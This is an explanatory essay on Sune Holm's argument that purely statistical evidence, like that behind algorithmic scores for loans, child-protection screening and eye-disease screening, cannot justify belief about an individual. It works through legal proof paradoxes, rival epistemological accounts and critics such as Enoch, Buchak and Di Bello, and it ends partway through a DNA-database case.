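# Sune Hannibal Holm on Statistical Evidence and Algorithmic Decision-Making

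## Why might a 99 per cent probability of guilt not be enough to convict?

Sune Holm is a philosopher in the Department of Food and Resource Economics at the University of Copenhagen. In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (*Synthese*, 2023), he argues that a bank, health service or welfare office has a reason not to base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm's prediction if the prediction shows only how common some property is among people with similar records. Other values can outweigh this reason. Holm thinks it has the same source as the widespread reluctance to convict a defendant on group statistics alone.

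Philosophers and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether purely statistical evidence can justify a conviction. Such evidence about an individual consists only of how common a property is in a group to which the individual belongs. Many scholars call it "naked" or "bare" statistical evidence and contrast it with individualised evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, which bears on the particular person or event, although they disagree about how to define the contrast. Inferring a probability about one member from a frequency in the group is called actuarial inference. In the standard puzzle cases, this inference yields a probability high enough to meet the legal standard of proof, if that standard is a matter of probability at all, but most people who consider the cases still refuse to find against the defendant.

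### The rodeo, the bus and the prison yard

The debate's best-known example, the gatecrasher, comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer 2021) quotes the example in full. A rodeo's organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, and all sides agree that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore .501. A civil claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers seem entitled to A's admission money. By the same reasoning, they could collect from all 1,000 spectators, and 499 of them would pay twice. Cohen thought it plainly unjust for A to lose when the agreed probability that he had paid was .499.

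A second example, the blue bus, is based on a real lawsuit. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to turn aside and she hit a parked car. She could say little about the bus except that it was very large. She sued Rapid Transit, which held the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street and whose timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run. The trial judge nevertheless directed a verdict for the company. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945) Justice Spalding, writing for the state's Supreme Judicial Court, upheld the verdict because a private or chartered bus could also have been using the street. He wrote that at most "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, but that proof required "actual belief" in the mind of the tribunal.

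Spalding put no figure on the chances, but philosophers later did. *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (Steele and Colyvan 2023) discusses a version in which a bus runs down a colour-blind woman on a street where 60 per cent of the buses belong to the blue company and 40 per cent to the red. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* (Adams 2023) raises the blue company's share to 80 per cent and compares this with a case in which an eyewitness who is reliable 80 per cent of the time identifies the bus as blue. According to Adams, large majorities of mock jurors in several experiments would not hold the company liable on the traffic figures, but mock jurors were willing to rely on the eyewitness.

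The prison yard case raises the problem in criminal law, with a much higher probability. In Holm's version, 100 prisoners are exercising when 99 of them suddenly attack and kill the only guard on duty. One prisoner takes no part, and nothing shows which one. Hank was in the yard, so the probability that he is guilty is 0.99. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, put the criminal standard at around 90 to 95 per cent, for those who want to express it as a probability. Hank's probability of guilt is well above that, yet most scholars would still acquit him. Holm and others credit the case to the legal scholar Charles Nesson, whose *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences* (1979) is about rules that let a jury infer one fact from another, for example that a man found at an illegal still was operating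 it. Nesson held that proof beyond reasonable doubt excludes an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt".

Holm then changes the evidence. An eyewitness testifies that Hank joined the attack, and the court knows the witness is right 95 per cent of the time. Most people would now accept a guilty verdict, even though 95 per cent is lower than 99 per cent.

Schauer thinks the rodeo and yard cases seem puzzling because the charge is vague. Courts start with a specified act and ask whether the defendant committed it. The organisers would have to prove that A made one particular fraudulent entry, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. If a prosecutor charged Hank with inflicting a particular knife wound, the probability that he did it would be 1 in 100. If Schauer is right, neither case involves a high probability that has to be explained away. The objection is weaker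 when the charge is taking part in a joint killing, which many legal systems allow without proof of who struck which blow. Schauer also accepts that it doesn't apply to the blue bus case, where the claimant has specified a single accident and the only doubt is about whose bus caused it.

### The arithmetic

If the court convicts all 100 people in the yard, it knows beforehand that it will punish one innocent person. Schauer draws attention to this guarantee of injustice, but ordinary trials can also make wrongful convictions almost certain. If 100 separate trials each rest on a witness whose accusations are true 95 times in 100, the court should expect to convict five innocent people, and the chance that it convicts none is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Convicting the whole yard produces fewer mistakes, but it differs in that the court can point to a particular hundred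 people and be certain that one of them is innocent.

Steele and Colyvan suspect that part of the reluctance to convict has nothing to do with statistics. Convicting Hank alone would be unfair when 99 other people are exactly as likely to be guilty, and a reader can easily mistake that unfairness for a defect in the evidence. They have no strong intuition against convicting all 100. They also doubt that readers really accept the story's premise that no video or other evidence can be found to identify the one who held back. These seem good reasons to treat the yard case as a prompt for theory rather than as data that any theory has to fit.

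The comparison with the eyewitness needs some care too. Holm introduces the witness as a variation on the yard and says that the probability of guilt goes down. That is true only if the testimony replaces the yard statistics. A court that began with even odds and then heard the witness would arrive at odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. But suppose the court also knows that 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked, and that the witness would accuse a guilty man 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 5 per cent of the time. The accusation then multiplies the existing odds by 0.95/0.05, which is 19:

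Odds of guilt = 99 × 19 to 1 = 1,881 to 1, or a probability of about 99.95 per cent.

On this reading the court convicts in the case with the higher probability and acquits in the case with the lower one, which is not puzzling. The puzzle arises only if the witness testifies in a case without the yard figures. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, compares a case in which 95 of 100 prisoners assault a guard with one in which a single prisoner does so and a witness who is accurate 85 per cent of the time names the defendant. Steele and Colyvan use a pair of bus cases in which the probabilities are equal. In the case with a witness, half the buses are blue and half are red, and she tells them apart correctly 60 per cent of the time. Her testimony therefore gives a probability of 0.6, the same as the traffic figures give in the case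 without a witness.

### The threshold view

Spalding's phrase "actual belief" may explain the reluctance. Perhaps a court has to believe that the defendant did it, and the yard statistics cannot justify that belief, however high they make the probability. Schmidt and colleagues describe a similar idea in German procedural law, under which a judge must be convinced of the alleged fact and a high probability alone is not enough.

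The simplest theory of justified belief is the threshold view, on which a person is justified in believing something if and only if its probability on the evidence exceeds some threshold *t*. The kind of evidence makes no difference, so if a probability of 0.95 based on a witness's testimony is enough to believe that Hank is guilty, a probability of 0.99 based on a headcount must be enough as well.

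Holm reports two objections to the threshold view. One is that the view makes it inconsistent to convict on the testimony and acquit on the statistics. This conflicts with common judgement, but the conflict doesn't settle whether the theory or the judgement should be revised. A defender of the view can reply that people are wrong about the yard, or that they trust eyewitnesses too much, and a few writers have defended relying on the statistics.

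The other objection concerns a lottery with a million tickets. The probability that a given ticket has lost is 0.999999, far above any threshold a court would set. Holm accepts that the ticket's owner should be extremely confident that it lost, but denies that the owner may rationally believe this, since the owner knows that for all anyone can tell it might have won. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery will pass any threshold below certainty. An owner who reasoned in the same way about every ticket would also believe that each one lost, while knowing that one of them won. Likewise, a juror who applied the threshold view to the yard would believe each of the 100 prisoners guilty, while knowing that one is not.

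Holm grants in a footnote that more can be said for the view, and cites Fassio and Gao (2020), who argue that a modified version can avoid the problem of statistical evidence. Other accounts also keep probability central. Bolinger argues that the support a conclusion needs depends on the stakes of being wrong, and that relying on group statistics raises the stakes by exposing the group's innocent members to new risks. Hank's 0.99 might then be too low even where a lower probability based on a witness was enough, without any deep defect in statistics as such. For Steele and Colyvan, the problem in the real cases is uncertainty about the statistical model, such as whether the traffic figures apply at one in the morning, and this uncertainty is a matter of degree.

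### What the statistics might lack

Holm sides with the epistemologists who think the kind of evidence matters, and he sets out four accounts of what the yard statistics lack. An older proposal comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986). As Schmidt and colleagues report it, evidence is individualised if it has an appropriate causal connection with the supposed fact that the defendant caused the harm. An accident causes a bystander to see it and so to testify about it, whereas the blue company's share of the traffic has no such connection with the accident.

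David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) replace causation with sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive to a claim if it would not have existed had the claim been false. If Hank had not attacked the guard, a good witness would not have reported seeing him do so. The yard statistics, on the other hand, would supposedly have been the same. (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher nevertheless deny that epistemological considerations can by themselves outweigh accuracy.)

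Taken literally, the claim about the yard is false. If Hank did attack, he is one of the 99. Had he not taken part, and had everyone else acted as they did, only 98 prisoners would have attacked. There would then have been no evidence that 99 of 100 did, so under the test, strictly applied, that evidence is sensitive to Hank's guilt. Thomson's account faces the same problem. Hank's taking part helped to make the total 99, and she would need to explain why that causal connection is not an appropriate one. Bolinger lists several critics who deny that statistical evidence always fails the sensitivity test.

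A defender of sensitivity can answer that the court would have convicted just as readily on 98 per cent, so the verdict would have been the same had Hank been innocent, even if the exact probability would have changed. That seems right about the yard. The bus case does not raise this difficulty, because a company's share of the traffic hardly depends on which bus was in one accident. Cohen's rodeo is harder for the defender. Had A paid, 500 people would have paid and 500 would not, so the probability would have fallen to exactly one half and the organisers would have lost. The verdict there is therefore sensitive to A's innocence, although with 600 gatecrashers the organisers would have won even if A had paid.

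Schmidt and colleagues raise a different objection to both accounts. If the witness is mistaken and Hank is innocent, no attack by Hank caused the testimony, and the testimony exists although he did nothing. It therefore fails both tests, and a court could not tell whether its evidence was individualised without first knowing whether the defendant was guilty. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher can reply by classifying testimony according to whether it passes the test when it is true. Schmidt and colleagues prefer a test that gives the same result whether or not the testimony is true.

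One answer uses normic support, a notion due to the philosopher Martin Smith. Evidence normically supports a claim if the claim's being false despite the evidence would need more explanation than its being true. Holm illustrates this with a coloured screen. Someone who sees a green screen and then learns that it is blue will look for a cause, such as odd lighting. Someone who knows only that a random draw gave green 999 chances in 1,000 will not, because blue should come up occasionally. In the yard, Hank's innocence would need no special explanation, since someone held back. If clear video showed Hank striking the guard and he turned out to be innocent, that would need an explanation, such as tampering or a double. The switch from 99 to 98 does not change this result, and neither does the possibility of a mistaken witness, since the witness's error would also need an explanation.

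Holm takes the idea of safety from the legal scholar Michael Pardo. Evidence for a claim is safe if there is no close possible world, meaning no way things could easily have gone, in which the evidence is true and the claim false. Holm's printed definition reverses the evidence and the claim, but his discussion of Hank has them in the right order. If Hank and the prisoner who held back had changed places, ninety-nine prisoners would still have attacked and the court would have the same evidence, but Hank would be innocent. This scenario makes two changes to the story where the sensitivity test made one, so whether the evidence is unsafe depends on how close such a world is to the actual one. Holm thinks it need not be very different. But a witness who errs once in twenty could easily have been wrong too, and safety distinguishes the witness's testimony from the statistical evidence only if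 the witness's errors tend to come from unusual circumstances.

The most recent of the four accounts Holm discusses is Elizabeth Jackson's (2020). She distinguishes C-evidence, which supports a claim but draws attention to the possibility that it is false, from B-evidence, which supports a claim without doing so, and holds that justified belief needs enough B-evidence. A juror cannot properly take in that 99 of 100 prisoners attacked without noticing that Hank might be the one who did not. Ordinary testimony does not have this effect. The account allows a juror to believe that Hank is guilty while aware of a possible mistake, if enough B-evidence supports the belief. Jackson accepts that how evidence is presented also matters, because real people respond to how they receive it. This is awkward for Holm's own example, because he introduces the eyewitness with a 95 per cent success rate, which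 draws attention to the chance that the witness is wrong.

Holm does not choose among the four accounts. He thinks that together they make a strong case that purely statistical evidence cannot justify belief, which is the premise he needs for what he calls the Merit Argument. Their agreement gives his premise some support, but less than four independent findings would, because theorists built or tested the accounts on the same few stories. Some evidence also suggests that the problem with statistical evidence is not about belief. Adams points to experiments in which people refused to hold a defendant liable even when they judged the statistics good enough to believe that the defendant was responsible. He concludes that the objection is moral, because a finding based on such evidence wrongs the person it goes against. Steele and Colyvan are not sure that experiments of this kind measure belief,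 since the participants may only have been repeating the probabilities given in the story.

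## How does Holm get from the courtroom to the algorithm?

The algorithms that most often support decisions about people are statistical models. A developer fits such a model to past cases with known outcomes. A loan model, for example, takes a new applicant's recorded features, such as credit history, employment and marital status, and returns a score for how likely someone with those features is to repay. If the scores are calibrated, they match the actual frequencies, so nine in ten of the people who score 9 out of 10 repay their loans.

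Holm thinks algorithmic classification works like the prison yard case. The algorithm uses a person's features to place them in a reference group of people with similar records, and the frequency of the property in that group becomes the person's score. Hank's only recorded feature is that he was in the yard, so his reference group is the 100 prisoners and his score is 99 out of 100. The algorithm then compares each score with a cut-off and classifies people as having the property or not. Holm assumes a cut-off that produces the most correct classifications. Since this is actuarial inference, he concludes that an algorithm's evidence about a person is purely statistical.

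Holm's argument covers only decisions that rest on the algorithm's output alone, although many real systems only advise the people who decide. One of his examples is based on a child-protection tool that helps staff screen calls, but in his version the tool screens them automatically, to isolate the value of the score. He defends the restriction partly because he expects more and more decisions to become automatic. He also thinks that if a score is not enough by itself, this will show why decision-makers need other kinds of evidence.

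### From merit to belief

Holm borrows his description of the decisions from Grant (2023). Someone has to decide whether to give a person a benefit or impose a burden on them, and some feature of the person morally justifies doing so. Holm calls this feature, Y, the merit property. He assumes that the people involved have already agreed on a merit property, and doesn't try to show which features deserve that status. He asks what evidence they need before they treat a particular person as having that property.

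His answer is the Subjective Decision Norm: a decision-maker D should allocate a resource R to a person *a* if and only if D is justified in believing that *a* is Y. The norm is subjective because it depends on D's evidence, which may be misleading. The Merit Argument has five steps.

1. If being Y is enough to make *a* someone to whom D should give R, then Y is a merit property for that allocation.
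2. If Y is a merit property for that allocation, then D must be justified, on D's evidence, in believing that *a* is Y when deciding to allocate R to *a*.
3. If D has only purely statistical evidence that *a* is Y, then D is not justified in believing it.
4. If algorithmic decision-makers have only purely statistical evidence that *a* is Y, then they cannot meet the Subjective Decision Norm.
5. Hence algorithmic decision-makers should not make allocative decisions on purely statistical evidence alone.

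Step 3 relies on the accounts of what statistical evidence lacks, such as normic support or safety, and step 4 applies step 3 to algorithms. Steps 1 and 2 have to show that the courtroom standard also applies to banks, clinics and welfare offices.

Holm supports step 1 with a story about a bank that lends to people who have a full-time job. The staff use a computer file showing who has one to mark the applicants to approve, but the computer breaks down before the bank pays out. They then have to reassess everyone using an algorithm that predicts from education and demographic features, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether an applicant has a full-time job. The evidence is now statistical, but applicants still merit a loan by having a full-time job, not by probably having one. An applicant with a full-time job merits the loan as much as before, even if the algorithm misclassifies them.

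That seems right, but it leaves open what the bank must believe before it lends. A bank could agree that only people with jobs merit loans and still lend to everyone who is 95 per cent likely to have a job, because it knows no better way to get the money to those who merit it. Holm sees this gap and asks why a high enough credence, or degree of confidence, should not be sufficient. He looks for the answer in the ethics of blame.

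### The stolen phone

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines someone who leaves a phone in a seminar room with two near-strangers, Jake and Barbara, one of whom steals it. The owner's only evidence is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, so the probability that Jake is the thief is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the owner had to bet and only money were at stake, it would be sensible to bet on Jake. Buchak nevertheless holds that the owner would not be justified in believing that Jake did it, or in blaming him. Jake could fairly object that the evidence is about men in general and not about him.

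As with Hank, an eyewitness changes the judgement. If men and women stole equally often and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reported seeing Jake take the phone, Buchak thinks the owner could believe that Jake took it, even though the probability would be slightly lower than in the original case.

Under Buchak's norm, one should blame a person if and only if one believes (or knows) that the person did wrong, and in proportion to how bad the act was, not how confident one is. If I am 99 per cent sure that you shoplifted a chocolate bar, and believe it, I should feel mildly indignant. If I am 20 per cent sure that you stole from a hungry orphan, I should feel no indignation, even if that act is a hundred times worse and the expected wrong is therefore about twenty times greater.

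When betting, a person following Buchak's norm for action chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Even an unlikely outcome can therefore affect the choice. Blame, by contrast, takes two separate judgements, first about what happened and then about how much blame would be fitting if that is what happened. Holm applies this two-step analysis to allocation, on which the bank must first reach a yes-or-no judgement about whether the applicant has the merit property, and only then judge whether the applicant should have the loan.

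### Is allocating like blaming?

Holm says he has argued for this parallel, but the argument seems to be the story of the broken computer, which concerns what merits a loan, not what a lender must believe. Buchak's explanation of why blame needs belief is also hard to transfer to lending. She suggests that resenting someone may partly consist in representing them as culpable. If so, "I'm not sure you took it, but I resent you for taking it" is close to incoherent, whereas it is ordinary for a lender to say, "I'm not sure you'll repay, but I'll take the chance." A lender can also adjust the treatment to the probability by charging a riskier borrower a higher rate, something Buchak says blame does not allow.

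Buchak also describes a decision that looks like an allocation and accepts that it may be based on statistics alone. A doctor must choose between two drugs. One works better for people with a certain harmless condition and the other for people without it, and testing for the condition is expensive and painful. The condition is much more common in a group defined by some innate characteristic, and the doctor knows nothing else relevant about the patient. Buchak thinks the doctor should choose based on whether the patient belongs to that group. Having the condition makes the first drug the right one to give, so it appears to be a merit property in Holm's sense, and the evidence for it is purely statistical. If Buchak is right about the doctor, step 2 is false as a general claim.

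She contrasts the doctor with a policeman who stops drivers at a checkpoint because members of their group are more often impaired on that road. She thinks he should not do this, even if it would make the road safer, because stopping someone implies a judgement about the person's character and prescribing a drug does not. By that standard, only some allocations resemble blame. A welfare office comes close to accusing a claimant when it stops a payment because a score marks them as a likely fraudster, and Holm's parallel is most convincing in such cases.

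In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre agree that a physician with only statistics to go on would be negligent to ignore them. But they also find the discomfort in cases where nobody is blaming anyone. It seems ridiculous to praise two particular philosophers for their courage merely because most philosophers are brave. It also seems wrong to choose one classmate over another for a joint assignment because children of that classmate's ethnic descent do better at mathematics on average, even if this is only a tie-breaker. The classmate case helps Holm because it concerns who gets an opportunity, but the help is limited because many readers will object to using ethnicity whatever they think about statistics. In *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, Quanbeck argues that beliefs can wrong people in a way that credences cannot, partly because of how belief relates to blame. That would strengthen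 Buchak's claim about blame, but it wouldn't show that the claim extends to loans.

### Hannah

In Holm's child-protection example, a county receives a growing number of calls reporting mistreatment and uses an algorithm to decide which ones a caseworker will investigate in person. When a call comes in about a girl named Hannah, the algorithm uses public records to give her a score of 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten children with features like hers suffer mistreatment. The county therefore sends nobody. Holm argues that if the evidence in the yard is too weak to punish Hank, the evidence here also seems too weak to find Hannah "guilty" of not being mistreated.

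The Subjective Decision Norm doesn't imply this result. The resource is a visit, and Holm says that the children who merit one are those who suffer mistreatment. Under the norm, the county should visit Hannah if and only if it is justified in believing that she is such a child. A probability of 0.3 plainly doesn't justify that belief on the threshold view or any of its rivals, so the county complies with the norm by not visiting her. If the county lacks a justified belief, the norm and step 2 rule out giving help but allow withholding it.

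To criticise the county, Holm has to reverse the description of the decision, so that "not mistreated" is the property to establish and closing the case is what the county allocates. The county's evidence for that property is a group frequency of 70 per cent, which by step 3 cannot justify belief. Under this description the county may not close the case, and under the first it may not send anyone, yet it has to do one or the other. The norm needs a default rule for which decision to take when the evidence justifies neither belief, and Holm does not supply one.

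The presumption of innocence gives criminal courts a default. Holm adapts an example of Grant's in which innocence is the merit property and acquittal is what it merits. If the Subjective Decision Norm governed acquittals, the court should acquit Hank only if it is justified in believing him innocent. The probability of his innocence is 1 per cent, so the court should not acquit. The norm supports the usual verdict on Hank only if guilt is the property that must be established.

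A rival rule avoids the difficulty by doing without belief. Let *p* be the probability that Hannah suffers mistreatment. If the county sends a caseworker, it risks a needless visit, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(needless visit). If it doesn't, it risks missing a real case, with an expected cost of *p* × C(missed case). Applying Buchak's norm for action, the county should choose the smaller expected cost, which means that it should visit if

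*p* > C(needless visit) / [C(needless visit) + C(missed case)].

If a missed case is nine times worse than a needless visit, the threshold for a visit is 1/10. Hannah's score of 0.3 is well above it, so she gets a visit although nobody believes that she is being mistreated. If a needless visit counts as one unit of harm, visiting 1,000 children with her score would do 700 units of harm, because 700 of the visits would be needless. Visiting none of them would do 2,700 units, because 300 cases would be missed at nine units each.

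Holm's county in effect uses the same formula but treats all errors as equally bad, because its cut-off maximises the number of correct classifications. This puts the threshold at one half. Hannah would get her visit if the county counted a missed case as more than two and a third times as bad as a needless visit. Much of the unease about her case probably comes from the cut-off and not from the statistical character of the evidence. The visit is also how the county would obtain individualised evidence about her, so requiring a justified belief before anyone could investigate would make such evidence harder to get.

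The cost-based rule also has a problem in the yard case. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the court should convict Hank. Anyone who accepts the rule for Hannah but rejects it for Hank needs to identify a relevant difference between the two decisions, and blame is an obvious candidate.

Blame also complicates the county's decision, because investigating parents can amount to suspecting them. Investigating them because of what happens in families with similar records resembles the policeman's stop. To the extent that the comparison with blame applies here, it gives the county a reason not to visit, which is not what Holm needs.

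### The accuracy objection

The objection Holm takes most seriously comes from the philosophers who proposed the sensitivity test. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) ask readers to choose the criminal justice system their children will live under. Courts in system A convict only on approved kinds of evidence, for example when they know that the accused is guilty. System B has lower epistemic standards but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They choose B and think that preferring A would be "epistemological fetishism". Holm concedes that, for loans and child protection, the Merit Argument seems to favour the counterpart of A even where an algorithm would get more cases right.

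Holm replies to Enoch and colleagues by developing a possibility they allow, that the kind of evidence might matter indirectly. Blame may require knowledge, and a guilty verdict may be so closely tied to blame that it requires knowledge too. They doubt that anyone can fill in the details plausibly, but Holm tries to do so for allocation. He argues that an allocation expresses a judgement about a person's merit, so a legitimate procedure, one whose results people should accept and conform to, must use evidence that can justify belief in that merit. On this view, accuracy alone is not enough. In terms he adapts from Buchak, the decision-maker has to be "settling" what the world is like, whereas someone who only maximises accuracy is "betting" on it.

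Holm is surely right that legitimacy can involve more than accuracy. A highly accurate lending procedure might still be unacceptable because of its effects on a particular group. But he adds a condition beyond accuracy because he claims that allocating expresses a judgement of merit, which repeats step 2. A reader who thinks a bank may simply take a chance on an applicant has no new reason to change their mind.

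Courts may also have a special reason to distrust statistics. Enoch and colleagues argue that convicting people on statistics alone weakens their incentive to obey the law. Suppose 98 per cent of a stadium crowd gets in without paying, and John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on the percentage alone, they will convict John whether he pays or not, so the law gives him almost no reason to pay. Hannah cannot choose whether she is mistreated, so a county that relies on her score does not weaken any incentive of hers. A loan score rewards repayment if it uses the applicant's own repayment record, but not if it uses only age and sex.

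In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (2021), Enoch, Fisher and Spectre extend the objection to every epistemic standard, including justified belief, and to child custody as well as crime. They concede that even if the designers of a legal system should care only about accuracy and other practical goods, an individual judge might properly refuse to convict without knowing that the defendant is guilty. This could help a caseworker who insists on being sure before closing a file. It is less useful to Holm, whose examples have no caseworker at that stage. The county that installs an automatic screen is designing a system, and Enoch, Fisher and Spectre do not allow designers to sacrifice accuracy for better evidence.

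### A reason that other values can outweigh

Holm weakens step 5 at the end of his article. The Merit Argument seems to rule out automatic screening for diabetic eye disease, which he finds hard to accept. He therefore treats the requirement of justified belief as a pro tanto reason that counts against relying on purely statistical evidence but can be outweighed by other values, such as accuracy and fairness. Those who introduce an algorithm must be open about the moral case for it and show why gaining efficiency is better, all things considered, than using a procedure with adequate evidence.

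This position is more believable, but the five steps, as written, don't establish it. If a health service may sometimes allocate appointments without justified beliefs about its patients, then the "only if" in the Subjective Decision Norm is false, and so is the "must" in step 2. Both the norm and the step need to be restated as claims about what decision-makers have reason to do. The conclusion is then that they have some reason not to rely on the algorithm alone.

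The retreat also weakens the link with blame. Buchak rejects the suggestion that blaming people on statistics is merely very bad, so that a high enough probability could make it worthwhile. Even if 99.9 per cent of people in someone's reference group steal, she thinks blaming the person on that basis is prohibited. If the same norm governed allocation, efficiency could not outweigh it. Holm can keep the analogy by weakening the prohibition on blame, which Buchak mentions as a possible revision of ordinary judgement. Otherwise he has to explain what allocation shares with blame, and why it produces a reason in allocation but a prohibition in blame.

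He doesn't say how strong the reason is either, which matters for the accuracy objection. Suppose caseworkers with individualised evidence would wrongly dismiss 60 calls in every 1,000 and an algorithm would wrongly dismiss 50. If Holm's reason is strong enough to favour the caseworkers, ten more children go without help for the sake of individualised evidence, which Enoch and colleagues would call fetishism. They would accept such a reason for breaking ties, or perhaps for spending more money, but never for making more mistakes. Their objection is weaker where the algorithm is only as accurate as the experts but saves them time, as in the eye-screening example.

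## Are algorithmic predictions really like the prison yard?

Holm's argument applies to algorithms only if their output is purely statistical, and he assumes that it is. His own example of eye screening makes this assumption hard to maintain. The example concerns diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and he models it on a real system called IDx-DR. *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* describes how that system works. A doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas, and if their quality is good enough, the software returns one of two results. Either it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or the result is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

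In Holm's version, a patient called Harry scores 2 out of 10, which means that two in ten people with images like his have the disease. The cut-off is one half, so the software classifies Harry as healthy and he gets no appointment.

Hank is in his reference group because he was in the yard, and he would have been there whether or not he attacked anyone. Harry is in his because of how his retina looks, and retinopathy changes how a retina looks, since damaged vessels leak and bleed. The evidence therefore has the kind of causal connection that Thomson asks for, and it probably passes the sensitivity test too. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease and 270 of them score above the cut-off. If Harry had been ill, he would most likely have been one of the 270 and would have got his appointment. This is compatible with a one-in-five chance that he is ill, because 20 of the 30 cases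 that the software misses could be among 100 patients who share his score. (A critic could reply that if Harry were ill, his disease would most likely be too mild to change the image much.)

Normic support gives the opposite result. If Harry turned out to have retinopathy, this would need no special explanation, such as a smudged lens or a mislabelled file, because two in ten patients with his score have it. So the accounts that Holm treats as jointly supporting his premise disagree about his medical example. Harry's case also differs from Hank's because the probability that Harry is healthy is only 0.8, which many people would think too low to justify belief, whatever the evidence.

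A loan score is more like the yard. A default next year can't have caused the applicant's present job or credit history. At best they share a cause with it, such as careless habits with money that lead to missed payments now and a default later.

But evidence about the future need not be purely statistical. Schmidt and colleagues imagine a mother who testifies that for years her son has been taking harder and harder drugs and getting into more and more trouble with the law. If he then stopped offending, people would look for an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a steady relationship. Her testimony therefore normally supports the prediction that he will reoffend.

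### Traces and predictors

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish diagnostic from predictive evidence. Evidence is diagnostic if the outcome causes it, as when a burglar leaves fingerprints, and predictive if it helps cause the outcome, as growing up in a violent household can make later violence more likely. Harry's image is diagnostic, and most of what goes into a loan score is predictive. Hank's presence in the yard came before the attack and allowed him to join in, so it is closer to the evidence behind a loan score.

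People are generally less uneasy about diagnostic evidence, but Di Bello and colleagues don't think courts should admit nothing else. Predictive evidence often helps a court to understand what happened, and diagnostic evidence can be biased. They imagine a society whose witnesses always tell the truth but are willing to testify only against Black defendants. What matters, in their view, is whether innocent people run different risks of conviction because of their race, gender or class. They call their principle causal equal protection:

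P(convicted | do[group = *g*], do[innocent]) is the same for every social group *g*.

The "do" means we imagine setting a value and letting its effects follow, instead of looking at people who already have that value. The principle requires that an innocent person's risk of conviction stay the same if we change their group. Evidence of childhood exposure to violence fails this requirement if poverty causes the exposure, because a court that relies on such evidence puts innocent poor defendants at greater risk of conviction than innocent rich ones.

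Di Bello and colleagues want to allow a footprint match as evidence, even though men are more likely than women to wear a US size 10. They argue that shoe size affects the verdict only through the crime, since it counts against a defendant only once investigators have found the print. But an innocent man who wears a size 10 matches the print as well as the burglar does, which raises his risk of conviction. The causal diagram therefore seems to need another arrow, from shoe size directly to the match. With that arrow, the principle would rule out the footprint match too.

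A later paper, *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025), proposes testing instead whether the evidence would still support the conclusion in a nearby possible world without the relevant injustice. The paper compares two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to locate crimes as they happen. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, but the first seems less fair. The paper's explanation is that past crime predicts future crime in these neighbourhoods partly because of segregation and disinvestment, whereas a camera would record an offender just as well in a just society.

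Some predictive evidence passes the test. Records of theft at a busy station do, because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too. Loi and colleagues think that a ZIP code would probably no longer predict creditworthiness without residential segregation, so a loan model that uses one fails. They also apply the test to medicine. If a drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, the diabetes passes as evidence about who will benefit, even where injustice has made diabetes more common. Unstable housing fails if it predicts poor results only because patients can't store the drug or get to appointments. When evidence fails, that is a reason for caution about using it to punish people or withhold something from them, but an additional reason to offer them help. Nobody can observe a just world, so Loi and colleagues ask only for reasonable confidence based on what is known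 about causes.

This is a useful way to sort the inputs to an algorithm, but it doesn't support Holm's analogy. The headcount in the yard doesn't result from segregation or poverty, so it passes the 2025 test, and as far as we can tell from the story, it satisfies causal equal protection too. Convicting Hank must therefore be wrong for some other reason.

### A match in a database

Schmidt and colleagues argue that software can produce individualised evidence even when its output is a probability. In 2012 police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder in California. A search of a national database had matched him to DNA from the scene, and nothing else connected him to the crime. A laboratory first estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match the sample by chance. The program TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA came from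 Chubbs than if it came from an unrelated Black person. According to a news report that Schmidt and colleagues cite, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury had to decide whether the DNA was enough.

They take the roughly 800,000 Black men living in California in 1977 as the possible suspects:

Odds that Chubbs was the source = 1.62 × 10¹⁸ / 800,000 ≈ 2 trillion to 1.

The same calculation with the laboratory's figure gives odds of 10,000/800,000, or 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. The case against Chubbs therefore depends almost entirely on TrueAllele, whose code is a trade secret. Schmidt and colleagues note the discrepancy and the secrecy, but assume for the sake of argument that it was right.

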